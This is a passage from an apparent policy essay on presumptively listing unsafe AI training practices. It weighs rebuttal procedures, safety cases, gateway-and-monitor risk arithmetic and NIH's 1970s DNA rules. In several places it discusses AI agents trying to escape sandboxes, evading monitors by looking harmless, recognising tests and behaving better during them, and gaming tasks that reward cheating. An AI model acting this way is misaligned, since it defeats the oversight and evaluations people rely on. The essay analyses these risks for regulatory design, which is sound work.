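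The number of days was easy to check, but it was weak evidence of the bank's purpose. Because banks make so many trades, they could have to rebut the presumption again and again, often for trades that could do little harm. In the formula, *p* and *H* were low for many of the trades that the presumption caught, while *c* recurred with every rebuttal. A list that covered only a few large training runs a year would have less of this problem, but an entry that covered every small experiment with an agent could fail in much the same way. This is a reason to exclude known harmless cases before the entry takes effect and to let a developer file once for a group of similar experiments.

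The Volcker Rule also has a coverage threshold. Congress has exempted most community banks, generally those with no more than $10 billion in assets whose trading assets and liabilities are 5% or less of total assets. That exemption couldn't help a large bank whose routine purchases fell within the 60 days. If covered AI developers made similar complaints, a regulator would have to change the entry itself, because raising the coverage threshold would exempt some developers from the whole list and leave the rest with the same faulty entry.

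## Rebutting the presumption

Several commenters who disliked the Volcker Rule's 60-day presumption asked how a bank could rebut it. AI developers would ask the same about a list of presumptively unsafe practices. Suppose a developer wants its agents to download software packages from four public websites during a six-week training run, through a monitored gateway that blocks everything else. The agents can reach live computers, so the draft entry on internet access covers the run, and the developer has to persuade the regulator before starting it.

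### Three grounds

The developer could argue that its practice isn't the listed one. If the "websites" were stored copies that returned an error whenever a page was missing, the entry wouldn't apply. The regulator should have to show that the entry's wording covers the practice, because there is no presumption until it does. A short written ruling would usually be enough to settle the dispute.

The developer could instead accept that the entry applies but argue that the danger is absent in this case. An agent built on a small model that can't write working code probably can't break into anything, even with an open connection. Or the developer could admit the danger and argue that its safeguards reduce it enough, as the developer with the gateway would.

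Many developers will want to argue all of these grounds at once. The regulator should make them state which ground each piece of evidence supports, because the evidence goes out of date in different ways. A claim that the model is too weak to do harm becomes less reliable with every week of training, while a claim about the gateway holds until somebody finds a flaw in it or changes its settings.

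### The AI Act's presumption

Developers can already rebut the EU AI Act's presumption that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. *Article 51* contains the presumption, and *Article 52*, from the European Commission's online guide to the Act, gives the procedure for rebutting it.

The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. According to *Recital 112*, part of the Act's explanatory text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, notice is required this early because companies plan large training runs and allocate the computing power in advance. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission therefore expects providers to estimate the total computing power before the main training run begins.

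When it notifies the Commission, the provider may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The guidelines suggest supporting these arguments with actual or forecast benchmark results. If the Commission isn't convinced, it must reject the arguments, so the provider bears the burden of persuasion.

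This rebuttal relies on the second ground, that the danger is absent. The third ground seems unavailable, since a good monitoring system around the model is not obviously one of the model's own characteristics.

Article 52 doesn't require a provider to pause training while the Commission reviews its arguments, and it sets no deadline for the Commission to answer. A provider whose model the Commission has designated on its own initiative can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has objective, detailed and new reasons. The article gives no such right to a provider whose model crossed the compute threshold and whose arguments the Commission rejected.

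It's also hard for a provider to know what it has to disprove. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act builds uncertainty about systemic risk into the law instead of resolving it, and makes the term a flexible but uncertain legal category. A developer could rebut the internet entry more easily, because that entry is meant to protect other people's computers and accounts.

### TikTok and the Digital Markets Act

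A rebuttal under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest online platforms, has already gone to court. The Act puts extra duties on "gatekeepers" and presumes that a company is one if it passes certain size tests. These include either a market value of at least €75 billion or annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion, as well as at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

Under Article 3(5), a company can argue that, exceptionally, it isn't a gatekeeper despite these numbers. The Commission has 45 working days to decide. It can reject arguments that do not "manifestly" call the presumption into question, and it can open a longer investigation if they do.

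In September 2023 the Commission designated ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, as a gatekeeper. ByteDance challenged the decision in the EU's General Court, in *ByteDance v Commission* (T-1077/23), and lost on 17 July 2024. It had three main arguments:

- Its market value came mostly from its business in China. The court answered that the high global value, together with TikTok's many European users, showed that the company had the money and the potential to profit from those users.
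- TikTok did not lock users in, and many of them also used rival networks. The court pointed out that TikTok had nevertheless grown very fast and had reached about half the size of Facebook and of Instagram in the EU.
- TikTok was a challenger to established companies. The court thought this might have been true in 2018, but TikTok had since strengthened its position even though rivals had launched competing short-video services.

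The court found some errors in the Commission's reasoning, but none that changed the result. ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice, which makes the final decision on how much a company must show to rebut the presumption.

Rebuttals under this law sometimes succeed. In 2023 the Commission accepted that Gmail, Microsoft's Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser were not important gateways between businesses and users, although all three met the numerical thresholds. In May 2024 it accepted a similar argument about TikTok's advertising service.

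### Drilling rigs and American merger law

American courts presume that a merger will harm competition if it would leave too few companies with too much of a market. *United States v. Baker Hughes* (1990) is the leading case on how companies can rebut that presumption. The Finnish company Tampella wanted to buy a French maker of underground drilling rigs from Baker Hughes, and the Justice Department sued to stop the sale. The department wanted the companies to show clearly that new competitors would enter the market quickly and effectively.

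The federal appeals court in Washington required less. Once the government has shown high concentration, the companies must produce evidence that the figures poorly predict the merger's effects. If they do, the government must produce more evidence, and it bears the burden of persuasion throughout. The court added that the stronger the government's initial case, the more evidence the companies need to rebut it.

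The companies won. So few rigs were sold that a single contract could move a manufacturer from last place in the market to first, which made market shares a poor guide to the future. The buyers were also experienced and typically insisted on confidential bids from several manufacturers.

| | AI Act, Article 52 | Digital Markets Act, Article 3(5) | American merger law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10^25 training operations | Company size and number of users | High market concentration |
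| What the company must do | Convince the Commission that the model presents no systemic risk | Manifestly call the presumption into question | Produce evidence that the figures mislead |
| Who loses if the evidence is evenly balanced | The company | The company, at the first stage | The government |
| Time limit for a decision | None in the article | 45 working days, or longer with an investigation | The court sets a timetable |

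An AI regulator that copied *Baker Hughes* would have to let a run start whenever the experts were evenly divided. That result is easier to accept for a merger, because a court can later order a company to sell a business it should not have bought. The European allocation of the burden makes more sense for a practice that can damage other people's computers within hours.

### Why some evidence fails

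ByteDance lost even though much of what it said was true. It argued that its value came mostly from China, but the law was concerned with its position in Europe. It also argued that TikTok's users weren't locked in, which was a reason to expect TikTok to be weak, but the growth figures showed that it wasn't. A developer would make a similar mistake if it argued that it had told its agents to leave outsiders alone when its own logs showed them trying to contact outsiders.

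The "challenger" argument failed because it was out of date. A test of last spring's model is out of date too, and AISI's trouble in July began with a judgment about internet access that it had made for earlier models. The drilling companies did better because they explained why the government's indicator was misleading in their market.

Other evidence fails to rebut the presumption because nobody outside the company can check it. OpenAI's leaders would base their proposed capability thresholds partly on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect the gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures come from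 its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. The figures may well be accurate, but a developer that bears the burden of persuasion needs figures that a reviewer can reproduce.

Developers will also want to describe how valuable the run is. Under the Digital Markets Act's recitals, the Commission should disregard efficiency arguments when it decides whether a company is a gatekeeper. An AI regulator should usually disregard a run's value when it judges a rebuttal, because it already counted the value of safe runs when it set the threshold.

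### The safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The *objectives* define "safe enough", which in the paper's example is a chance of less than one in ten million per year that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The *arguments* break each objective into smaller claims that together imply it. The *evidence* supports those claims, and the *scope* gives the conditions under which the case holds. In the paper's example, a developer has to write a new case once further training exceeds 10% of the original training compute.

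This format suits a presumptive list because reviewers of a safety case start by assuming that the system is unsafe. It also requires more of developers than California's law does. A company has to explain why following its own safety framework keeps the risk acceptable, not just show that it followed the framework.

Safety cases became common in energy, petrochemicals and transport after accidents between the 1960s and 1980s. Critics had argued that fixed design rules gave companies too little reason to assess a system's safety as a whole. In nuclear power, a regulator must approve the safety case before licensing a plant. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. They also acknowledge that some critics believe safety cases create false assurance.

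A developer can argue that its system can't cause serious harm, that control measures prevent the harm, that the system would reliably avoid causing it even if it could, or that other AI systems have verified its safety. In 2024, Buhl and colleagues expected early safety cases to rely on the first argument, the only one with reasonably established methods. The leading developers may no longer be able to make that argument about hacking. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI determined in August that its Astra model may have what the company calls a "Critical" level of cyber capability. A developer would have to rebut the presumption for such a model mainly with control measures.

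OpenAI has begun to write safety cases for its own reinforcement learning runs. In its September guidelines, it calls these safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

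The journalist 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that under the guidelines, someone other than the case's author looks for holes in the case, assesses the risk independently, and writes a dissent that the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.

Outsiders are not fully convinced. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares AI safety cases with those in established safety-critical industries and finds significant limitations in the current work on AI. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi thinks OpenAI's guidelines would be a big improvement but doubts that they would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He is also wary of listing the remaining risks one by one, presumably because the list may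 leave out the one that matters.

That is a good reason not to treat a list of known gaps as complete. But the regulator should still require one so that reviewers know where to look first.

### What a thousand clean runs would show

The simplest evidence for the four-website plan would be a record of trial runs without an incident. Suppose each run has a chance *q* of an incident. The chance of no incidents in *n* independent runs is (1 − *q*)^*n*, which is close to *e*^(−*nq*) when *q* is small. This falls to 5% when *nq* is about 3, so after *n* runs without an incident, the 95% upper bound on the incident rate is about 3/*n*.

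The example in the previous section produced a listing threshold of 0.3%. To show a rate below that, a developer would need about 1,000 clean runs, or about 1,580 runs in total if one went wrong.

The regulator has to choose both the risk it will accept and how confident it wants to be that the true risk is lower. Asking only whether the run is "more likely than not" safe would be a bad standard, since a run with a 49% chance of disaster would pass. The second choice changes the amount of evidence a great deal:

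| Confidence that the rate is below 0.3% | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 231 |
| 95% | 998 |
| 99% | 1,533 |

These figures depend on the runs being independent, but runs often share a model, a set of tasks and a gateway. One wrong setting could make a whole batch unsafe, and in AISI's exercise some agents used what earlier agents had left behind. Suppose the developer does its 1,000 runs in 20 batches of 50, with a correlation of 0.1 between results in the same batch. A standard correction divides the 1,000 by 1 + 49 × 0.1, or 5.9. The runs then provide about as much information as 170 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.3% to about 1.8%.

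The runs also have to resemble the real activity. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some staff a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that existing pre-deployment tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access to it. The company concluded that a test should match real use in the mix and length of tasks. A thousand ten-minute trials may therefore reveal little about an agent that works for days.

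Models can also detect that they are being tested and behave better as a result. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's guidelines recommend tracking how often this happens and setting levels at which it blocks a run. If the model detected the test in half of the 1,000 trials, only the other 500 would be good evidence, and the bound would double to 0.6%. If it detected the test in all of them, the clean record would be almost no evidence of how it behaves when it does not detect a test.

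The biggest problem is probably scale, because a trial might be a single attempt at a task, while the training run might contain 10,000 attempts. To show that the whole run had less than a 0.3% chance of an incident, the developer would need about ten million attempts without one, and the model would keep changing during those attempts.

### A safety case for the four websites

The developer would therefore do better to base its case on the gateway and the monitoring, which it can test directly. The numbers in this example are invented.

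| Claim | Evidence | Known gap |
|---|---|---|
| The agents can reach only the four sites | Network settings; 150 independent attempts by outside testers to reach other computers, all blocked | The model may be more skilled than the testers |
| At those sites, the agents can only download | Gateway records; tests on copies of the sites | A site may change how it handles requests |
| If an agent gets past the gateway, a monitor stops it before it does harm | 30 staged escapes in a sealed copy of the system, all caught in time | Staged escapes may look different from real ones |
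| The agents rarely try to go elsewhere | 1,000 clean trial runs | The model may recognise the trials |

The reviewer could disregard the last claim and assume that an agent will make a serious attempt at some point. By the same 3/*n* rule, the 150 blocked attempts suggest that the gateway fails at most 2% of the time, and the 30 caught escapes suggest that the monitor fails at most 10% of the time. From only 180 tests, the reviewer could then estimate that both would fail together in about 0.2% of attempts, which is below the 0.3% threshold.

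However, the multiplication works only if the monitor is as good at catching agents that have beaten the gateway as it is at catching the staged escapes. An agent capable enough to beat the gateway may also be better at looking harmless. If the monitor missed half of such agents, the risk would be 1% per attempt and the rebuttal should fail. The reviewer should therefore ask for harder staged escapes. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models attack its own containment, and a regulator could reasonably expect something similar, inside a sealed environment.

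The total risk also depends on the number of attempts. Ten serious attempts at 0.2% each would bring it to about 2%. If the run paused after the first attempt that the gateway blocked, the total would stay near 0.2%. The reviewer could recommend clearing the run on that condition.

The second claim needs separate attention because an agent that could do more than download might harm an approved site without leaving the permitted route, and the calculation above doesn't include that risk. If the tests on copied sites were weak, the developer could replace the live sites with a stored collection of packages and would no longer need a rebuttal.

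### From filing to appeal

The following procedure might work. Its limit of 45 working days comes from the Digital Markets Act, and the other time limits are only suggestions.

| Step | What happens | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Filing | The developer submits the safety case, the internal dissent and its answer to the dissent | Before the activity starts |
| First check | The regulator accepts the filing as complete or lists what is missing | 10 working days |
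| Review | An independent reviewer questions the developer and repeats selected tests | Within the 45 days for a decision |
| Decision | The regulator clears the activity, clears it with conditions or refuses, and gives reasons | 45 working days from a complete filing |
| Appeal | A technical panel hears the case, and either side can then go to court on points of law | 30 working days for the panel |

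The activity should wait for a decision. OpenAI has shown that a large developer can work this way, though with some drawbacks. When it reviewed its paused workloads after the Hugging Face breach, it prioritized moving safety work to the new secure environments, Help Net Security reports. A regulator could similarly review safety research first.

If the regulator misses its deadline, the appeal panel could order it to decide within ten working days. If the regulator still failed to act, the panel could decide the case itself. Automatic clearance would reward developers for submitting more documents than the regulator could read, while making developers wait indefinitely would be unfair.

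The regulator should choose the reviewer and charge the developer, since a reviewer who depends on the developer for future work has a reason to be lenient. OpenAI chose its own evaluators in November. It agreed to give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to material such as unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro. That is about the right range of material for a serious review.

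The terms for publication are more restrictive. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's account of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. thezvi thinks the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had pledged.

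For a legal review, the regulator and its reviewer should see everything, under a duty of secrecy. The public should see the decision, the developer's claims and a description of anything removed. Reviewers should have the right to explain the effect of removals, as Apollo does. Apollo's team of six is working inside OpenAI for four months, about twice as long as 45 working days, so reviewers may need to know a company's systems before it files.

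Published reasons would also help later developers avoid repeating what had failed, and they would give whoever hears an appeal something to examine. ByteDance's case took about eight months even under an accelerated procedure, and the court refused to suspend the decision in the meantime. An appeal that long would be useless to a developer planning a six-week run, so the technical panel matters more than the court.

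Without such a procedure, disputes may go straight to judges. Florida's attorney general has asked a court for an emergency order halting ChatGPT's development until it has guardrails approved by a third party, thezvi reports. The judge would face many of the same technical questions, but without a specialist reviewer or a structured filing.

### Is the presumption a ban under another name?

Many developers will object that nobody can yet prove an advanced AI system safe, so a regulator that demands proof is effectively imposing a ban. They have a point. Buhl and colleagues write that there is no known way to reliably assure the safety of future systems with much more dangerous capabilities, and that finding one may take research breakthroughs.

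But this heavy burden is possible to meet because the scope of a rebuttal is narrow. The developer with the gateway has to show only that its agents are very unlikely to harm anyone through one particular route over six weeks, not that its model is safe in general. Engineers have long experience of testing network barriers, although the Hugging Face breach showed that they can be wrong about a barrier they trust.

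The objection is correct for recursive self-improvement, because specialists can't yet agree on what would make it acceptable. Buhl and colleagues accept the equivalent result for deployment, that developers should not deploy sufficiently advanced systems until somebody can write an adequate safety case for them.

The regulator should at least be open about this. For each entry, it could publish a hypothetical rebuttal that it would accept, like the one for the four websites. If its own experts can't write one, it should call the entry a ban and justify it as one.

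### Would rich developers out-argue the regulator?

Other critics expect the opposite problem, that inadequate safety cases will pass. A frontier developer can pay dozens of experts to write a thousand-page case, and the regulator may have three people to read it. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that this might sometimes happen, because review depends on judgment. That judgment also leaves room for favours, and a regulator that never has to specify good practice may come to rely on the industry's expertise instead of building its own.

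This seems to me the harder objection for a practice like live internet access, where a plausible case is easy to write.

Putting the burden of persuasion on the developer gives some protection against long or confusing filings, because the developer loses if the reviewer can't tell whether the filing is right. Under the *Baker Hughes* rule, by contrast, a developer could win by creating enough confusion.

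The regulator can also set its own terms for the review. It could limit the length of the developer's main argument and require the developer to submit internal dissent, which comes from somebody who knows the system. It could also repeat a few tests that it chooses, as Buhl and colleagues recommend, since one failed repetition may reveal more than hundreds of pages.

The regulator could also test its reviewers by giving them old safety cases with deliberate faults added. If reviewers passed 10 out of 50 faulty cases, the estimated error rate would be 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 33%. The regulator could use this estimate as *e* in the listing rule. A very high *e* would be a reason to replace the presumption with a ban until the reviewers improved.

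Common standards would make weak filings easier to spot. OpenAI argues that international standards could create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, thezvi reports. The companies know a lot about which tests are informative, so the regulator should use their work, but it should decide for itself how much evidence is enough.

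### Conditions, time limits and withdrawal

Most successful rebuttals would probably end in a conditional clearance. For the four websites, the regulator could allow the run for six weeks, with only the named model and those four addresses. The developer would keep records that nobody can alter, which OpenAI's guidelines also recommend. The run would pause after the first blocked attempt to reach another computer. A mistyped address could also trigger a pause, so staff would need a quick way to identify false alarms.

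This condition treats an attempt as a warning even if it does no harm. Similarly, thezvi wants OpenAI to count an attempt as a misalignment incident even when a safeguard stops it. Learning from blocked attempts does much less harm than learning from break-ins, though developers may complain about the interruptions.

A clearance should expire after a fixed time, and sooner if the model becomes much more capable. Buhl and colleagues describe a good safety case as one that the developer updates regularly and after events such as the discovery of a new way around a safeguard. To renew a clearance, the developer could file only what had changed and the record from the first clearance period. That record would be better evidence than the original trials because it would come from real training.

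New evidence may also undermine a clearance before it expires. 卜 reports that under OpenAI's guidelines, a problem that might invalidate a safety case, such as a new security flaw, triggers a plan to pause all the affected runs. A law could require the same pause and a report to the regulator within 24 hours. Before restarting, the developer would have to show that it had fixed the problem.

A developer that promptly reports a flaw should lose its clearance but not be fined, since a fine would give it a reason to keep quiet. A developer that hid the flaw when it filed should face a penalty. The regulator should also record which claims each clearance depends on. Then, if several developers use the same gateway software and one of them finds a flaw in it, the regulator can suspend all the clearances that depend on that software the same day.

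## Adding, revising and removing entries

Suspending a developer's clearance doesn't change the list itself, so the regulator needs a separate procedure for revising an entry if new evidence shows that it covers harmless work or leaves out something dangerous. The regulator should adopt this procedure before it publishes the first entry. American biologists had problems in the 1970s with a list that was published without one.

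### The experiments that biologists prohibited in 1976

Recombinant DNA techniques let scientists take a gene from one organism and put it into another, often a bacterium. In 1973 a group of scientists worried that they might accidentally make a harmless bacterium highly infectious, though nobody had seen this happen. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a history written for Congress, says that a National Academy of Sciences panel asked researchers to postpone certain experiments. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, and recommended matching each experiment's containment to its supposed risk.

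The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, turned this advice into guidelines in June 1976. Most experiments could go ahead in suitably secure laboratories, often with weakened bacteria. Six classes could not:

1. Cloning DNA from the more dangerous disease-causing organisms and tumour viruses
2. Making recombinant DNA with genes for potent toxins, such as botulinum toxin or snake venom
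3. Making a plant disease more severe or able to infect more species
4. Releasing any organism that contains recombinant DNA into the environment
5. Giving microbes resistance to a useful drug when they aren't known to acquire it naturally
6. Growing more than 10 litres of a culture known to make harmful products, unless NIH's advisory committee approved the work as a direct benefit to society

At first the guidelines bound only researchers with NIH money. Other federal agencies soon adopted them, and most companies complied voluntarily.

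Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director at the time, recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the guidelines promised frequent revision but included no procedure for it. Within six months they clearly needed changing. The molecular biologists who drafted them had not consulted enough experts on infection, who understood how unlikely it was that the usual laboratory bacterium, *E. coli* K-12, could start an epidemic. NIH also had no power to make minor changes quickly. The guidelines barely changed for two and a half years while NIH rewrote them, held hearings, answered objections about environmental law and defended two lawsuits.

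The revised version took effect on 2 January 1979. It kept the prohibitions, but after public notice and advice from the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, the director could now make an exception for a particular experiment and set its containment. Revision also became routine, and NIH had to publish any proposed change at least 30 days before the committee discussed it in public, after which the director decided. The committee gained 14 new members, including six who were not biologists. Fredrickson adds that the new rules provided for their own elimination once nobody needed them.

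### The polyoma tests and the relaxation

NIH also tested the danger directly. In a maximum-containment laboratory, Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and their colleagues put the DNA of polyoma, a mouse tumour virus, into *E. coli* K-12 and exposed mice to the bacteria. Mice catch polyoma very easily, so this was a good test of whether the bacteria could pass on a viral infection. Opponents sued to stop the experiment, but in March 1978 a federal court refused to block it.

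The results appeared in 1979. Bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA did not infect the mice, whether the mice ate them or were injected with them. In a related experiment, the researchers used a virus that infects bacteria to carry two linked copies of the polyoma DNA. Injecting this material infected some mice, but far less efficiently than polyoma itself.

These tests were reassuring about the risk from viral DNA, though the result with two copies meant that it wasn't zero. They couldn't show the risk from other routes to harm, such as a bacterium making a toxin. But they supported what the infection experts had been saying about K-12, which was important because roughly 80% of recombinant DNA studies used that strain.

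In January 1980 NIH lowered the containment for some K-12 experiments and let many researchers notify a local committee instead of NIH. It relaxed the rules again that November, and in July 1981 it exempted K-12 research. Meanwhile two biologists, David Baltimore and Allan Campbell, had proposed making the guidelines voluntary, which would have kept the prohibitions but removed every penalty for ignoring them. A later draft from the advisory committee dropped the prohibitions too and only warned against cloning toxin genes and spreading drug resistance.

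The committee eventually preferred a proposal by Susan Gottesman, who chaired its working group on revision. Johnson reports that the vote was 17 to 3. Gottesman's version, which NIH published in April 1982, kept the guidelines mandatory for institutions with NIH funding but replaced outright prohibitions with prior review of the experiments that still seemed risky. In June the committee declined to add an entry on biological weapons because a 1972 treaty already covered them.

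The switch from prohibition to approval had its own problems. In 1983 NIH approved a field test of bacteria altered to protect crops from frost. Opponents sued, and in 1985 a federal appeals court upheld an order stopping the test because NIH had not properly assessed its environmental effects. Some approval requirements also lasted a long time. NIH (1998) still required public notice, committee review and the director's approval before a few kinds of experiment could start, including some on drug resistance.

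### What an AI regulator could copy

NIH had a reasonable list for 1976 but no quick way to correct it, and its opponents turned their attention from the experiments to the legality of the changes. The most useful lesson is that an AI regulator should be able to fix a definition or add an exclusion without rewriting the whole list. It should also consult people outside the entry writers' field. For the internet entry, those people would include network engineers and open-source maintainers, who know more than AI researchers about what an unwanted visitor can do.

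NIH was also right to pay for an experiment designed to produce the feared result. An AI regulator could do the same by putting the most capable agents in a sealed copy of a developer's network, giving them a strong reason to leave, and seeing how far they got. It would learn more this way than by waiting for accidents. The polyoma lawsuit shows that people may object to such tests, and the AI Security Institute's experience in July is a reason to take that objection seriously.

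However, evidence about AI will go out of date much sooner. *E. coli* K-12 is a single strain that changed little between 1976 and 1981, so a good experiment on it could settle a question for most of the field. AI developers replace their models every few months, usually with more capable ones, so a test showing that one model stays inside its sandbox is weak evidence about its successor. Unlike bacteria, models can also sometimes tell when they are in an experiment. An AI regulator that relaxes an entry should expect that it may have to tighten it again.

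In 1976 the harm was entirely conjectural, and the danger turned out to be smaller than many people had feared. But AI agents have already broken into outside companies' computers, so the entry on live internet access may not look as overcautious in ten years as the rules on K-12 do now. Self-sustaining loops of AI research are a closer comparison, because most of the danger is still a prediction and a decisive experiment might change many people's minds in either direction.

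NIH also had the advantage that researchers needed its money, so it could enforce the guidelines through grants, without a new statute. Frontier developers mostly raise their own money, so an AI list needs legal force from the start, which makes a mistaken entry more harmful.

### A stricter test from product safety

NIH listed experiments on very little evidence, but American product safety law has a much more demanding test. Section 15(j) of the Consumer Product Safety Act, added in 2008, lets the Consumer Product Safety Commission specify product features whose presence or absence automatically counts as a "substantial product hazard". The feature must be readily observable and already covered by a voluntary standard. That standard must have been effective in reducing injuries, and manufacturers must substantially comply with it.

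The Commission has used this power against hand-held hair dryers that lack protection from electric shock if they fall into water, and against certain children's jackets with drawstrings, which can catch on playground slides or bus doors. An inspector can see a drawstring, and the rule mainly affected the few manufacturers that hadn't already removed them. A manufacturer can dispute whether its jacket has a listed drawstring but not whether such a drawstring is dangerous, so in that respect the listing works more like a flat ban than a presumption.

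The table applies the same test to four AI practices.

| Practice | Observable feature | Effective voluntary standard | Substantial compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training agents with live internet access | Yes, in network settings | Standards exist, but their effect is unproven | Partial: OpenAI has stopped, and Anthropic has begun to restrict access |
| Grading a model's written reasoning | Yes, in the graders' inputs | None shared across the industry | No: OpenAI avoids it, but DeepSeek has done it |
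| Continuing to train on tasks that reward cheating | Partly, because an inspector must know what the developer found | None | Unknown |
| Weak security for dangerous weights | Partly, through outside testing | Companies' own frameworks, with no proven effect | Claimed by many, hard to check |

None of the four passes yet. Live internet access comes closest, since an inspector can observe it and the American agencies' voluntary practices of October 2026 cover it. But those practices are less than two months old, and nobody has shown that they prevent break-ins.

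The section 15(j) test would therefore be a poor way to decide what goes on the list first. A regulator that waited for an effective standard and wide compliance would act only after the industry had mostly solved the problem. A new entry should need only a demonstrated route to harm, a reasonable case that the danger exceeds the threshold in the listing rule, and wording that inspectors can apply.

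The test is more useful for turning a presumption into a ban. If nearly every developer has given up a practice and an effective standard exists, a ban would probably be a small burden on the rest, who could follow the standard instead. A regulator could adopt the presumption against live access now and consider a ban once a few years of records showed that the alternatives worked for small developers as well as for OpenAI.

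### From proposal to expiry

Anyone should be able to propose a change to the list, including a company whose servers an AI agent has damaged and an employee who has to stay anonymous. The regulator would have to answer each serious proposal with reasons, perhaps within 60 days. It should also start its own review after an accident, after several blocked attempts of the same kind, or when a new model can do something that earlier ones couldn't.

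The next table shows how this might work. The time limits are suggestions.

| | Ordinary entry | Urgent entry | Removal or narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence needed | A demonstrated route to harm and an estimate of error costs | Signs that serious harm could happen before the ordinary process ends | Tests or records showing that the danger is below the threshold, or that the cost is too high |
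| Public comment | 30 days before the decision | After the entry takes effect | 30 days before the decision |
| Start | 60 days after the decision | Immediately | Immediately |
| End | After three years, unless renewed | After 180 days, unless it passes the ordinary process | Open to reversal if a new model changes the evidence |

American rulemaking can be much slower than this timetable, so the statute would have to shorten the ordinary process for the regulator to meet it. An urgent entry should expire automatically because the regulator will have written it in a hurry.

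Automatic expiry is riskier for ordinary entries, because an understaffed regulator might miss the three-year date and lose a good entry. A missed date could instead turn the presumption into a duty to notify until the regulator finishes its review.

Removing an entry should require about as much evidence as adding one. If removal were much harder, the list would fill up with old entries, and reviewers would have less time for the dangerous cases. American bank regulators took almost six years to drop their 60-day presumption about trading, although banks had complained about it for much of that time.

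### A floor that cannot fall

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), treats removal differently. The law would cover developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each developer would publish a safety framework, and a federal regulator would set minimum standards for these frameworks.

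The regulator would revise those standards on a fixed cycle, though the blueprint does not specify its length. It would draw on developers' published commitments, technical analysis from the government's testing centre, independent research and its own examiners' findings. The standards would cover five areas of risk, including hacking and automated AI research. The regulator could add areas but not remove these five, because Congress would have written them into the statute.

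After each cycle, the standards could not fall below the level already set. Self-regulation lets a company weaken its own commitments whenever it likes, which ARI wants to prevent. Anthropic did roughly this in February 2026, when it dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. A regulator under political pressure could also weaken its standards, and this rule would give it a reason to refuse.

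Under ARI's blueprint, the regulator may loosen a technical standard when safety methods improve, as long as the public has at least the same margin of safety. In the four-website example, the reviewer put the combined failure rate at about 0.2% (2% for the gateway times 10% for the monitor). If a new monitor failed only 1% of the time, a gateway that failed 20% of the time would give the same combined rate, provided the two failures were independent. The regulator could then accept the cheaper gateway.

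By the same reasoning, a regulator could remove an entry that turns out to be mistaken. If experiments showed that rewarding a model for readable reasoning never hides misbehaviour, the regulator could stop treating the practice as unsafe without putting anyone in more danger. NIH's relaxation of the K-12 rules would probably have passed this test too. But opponents of a removal could always say that the evidence was incomplete and that the margin had therefore fallen, and a cautious regulator might keep the entry to avoid the argument.

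ARI's floor is harder to defend when the regulator has misjudged the burden of listing a practice rather than the danger of the practice. Suppose the regulator lists live internet access because it believes that stopping a safe run does little harm, then learns that stored web pages are a much worse substitute than OpenAI had suggested. The entry may now do more harm than good, but removing it would expose the public to slightly more risk, which the floor seems to forbid.

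A better rule might apply the floor to the regulator but not to the legislature. The regulator could add, rewrite or remove entries as the evidence changed, but could not accept more risk than the statute allowed. Only Congress could raise that limit. This would keep most of the protection against quiet backsliding, and elected politicians would have to publicly defend any decision to accept more risk.

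### Emergency orders and the nine-year limit

ARI also accepts that its standards cycle will sometimes be too slow. Certain senior officials, specified by office in the statute, could order a developer to halt training, stop using a model internally or withdraw it from the public. The order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did so, the order would stay in force during an expedited review, but would lapse if the court didn't rule within a fixed period. The court could uphold the order only if there was substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

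California's proposal puts more of the burden of going to court on the developer. In November a state panel recommended giving officials a similar shutdown power. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that an order would apply immediately, that the developer could ask a court to suspend it, and that officials would have to lift it once the danger had passed. If neither side went to court, ARI's order would end after three days, while California's would continue until officials lifted it.

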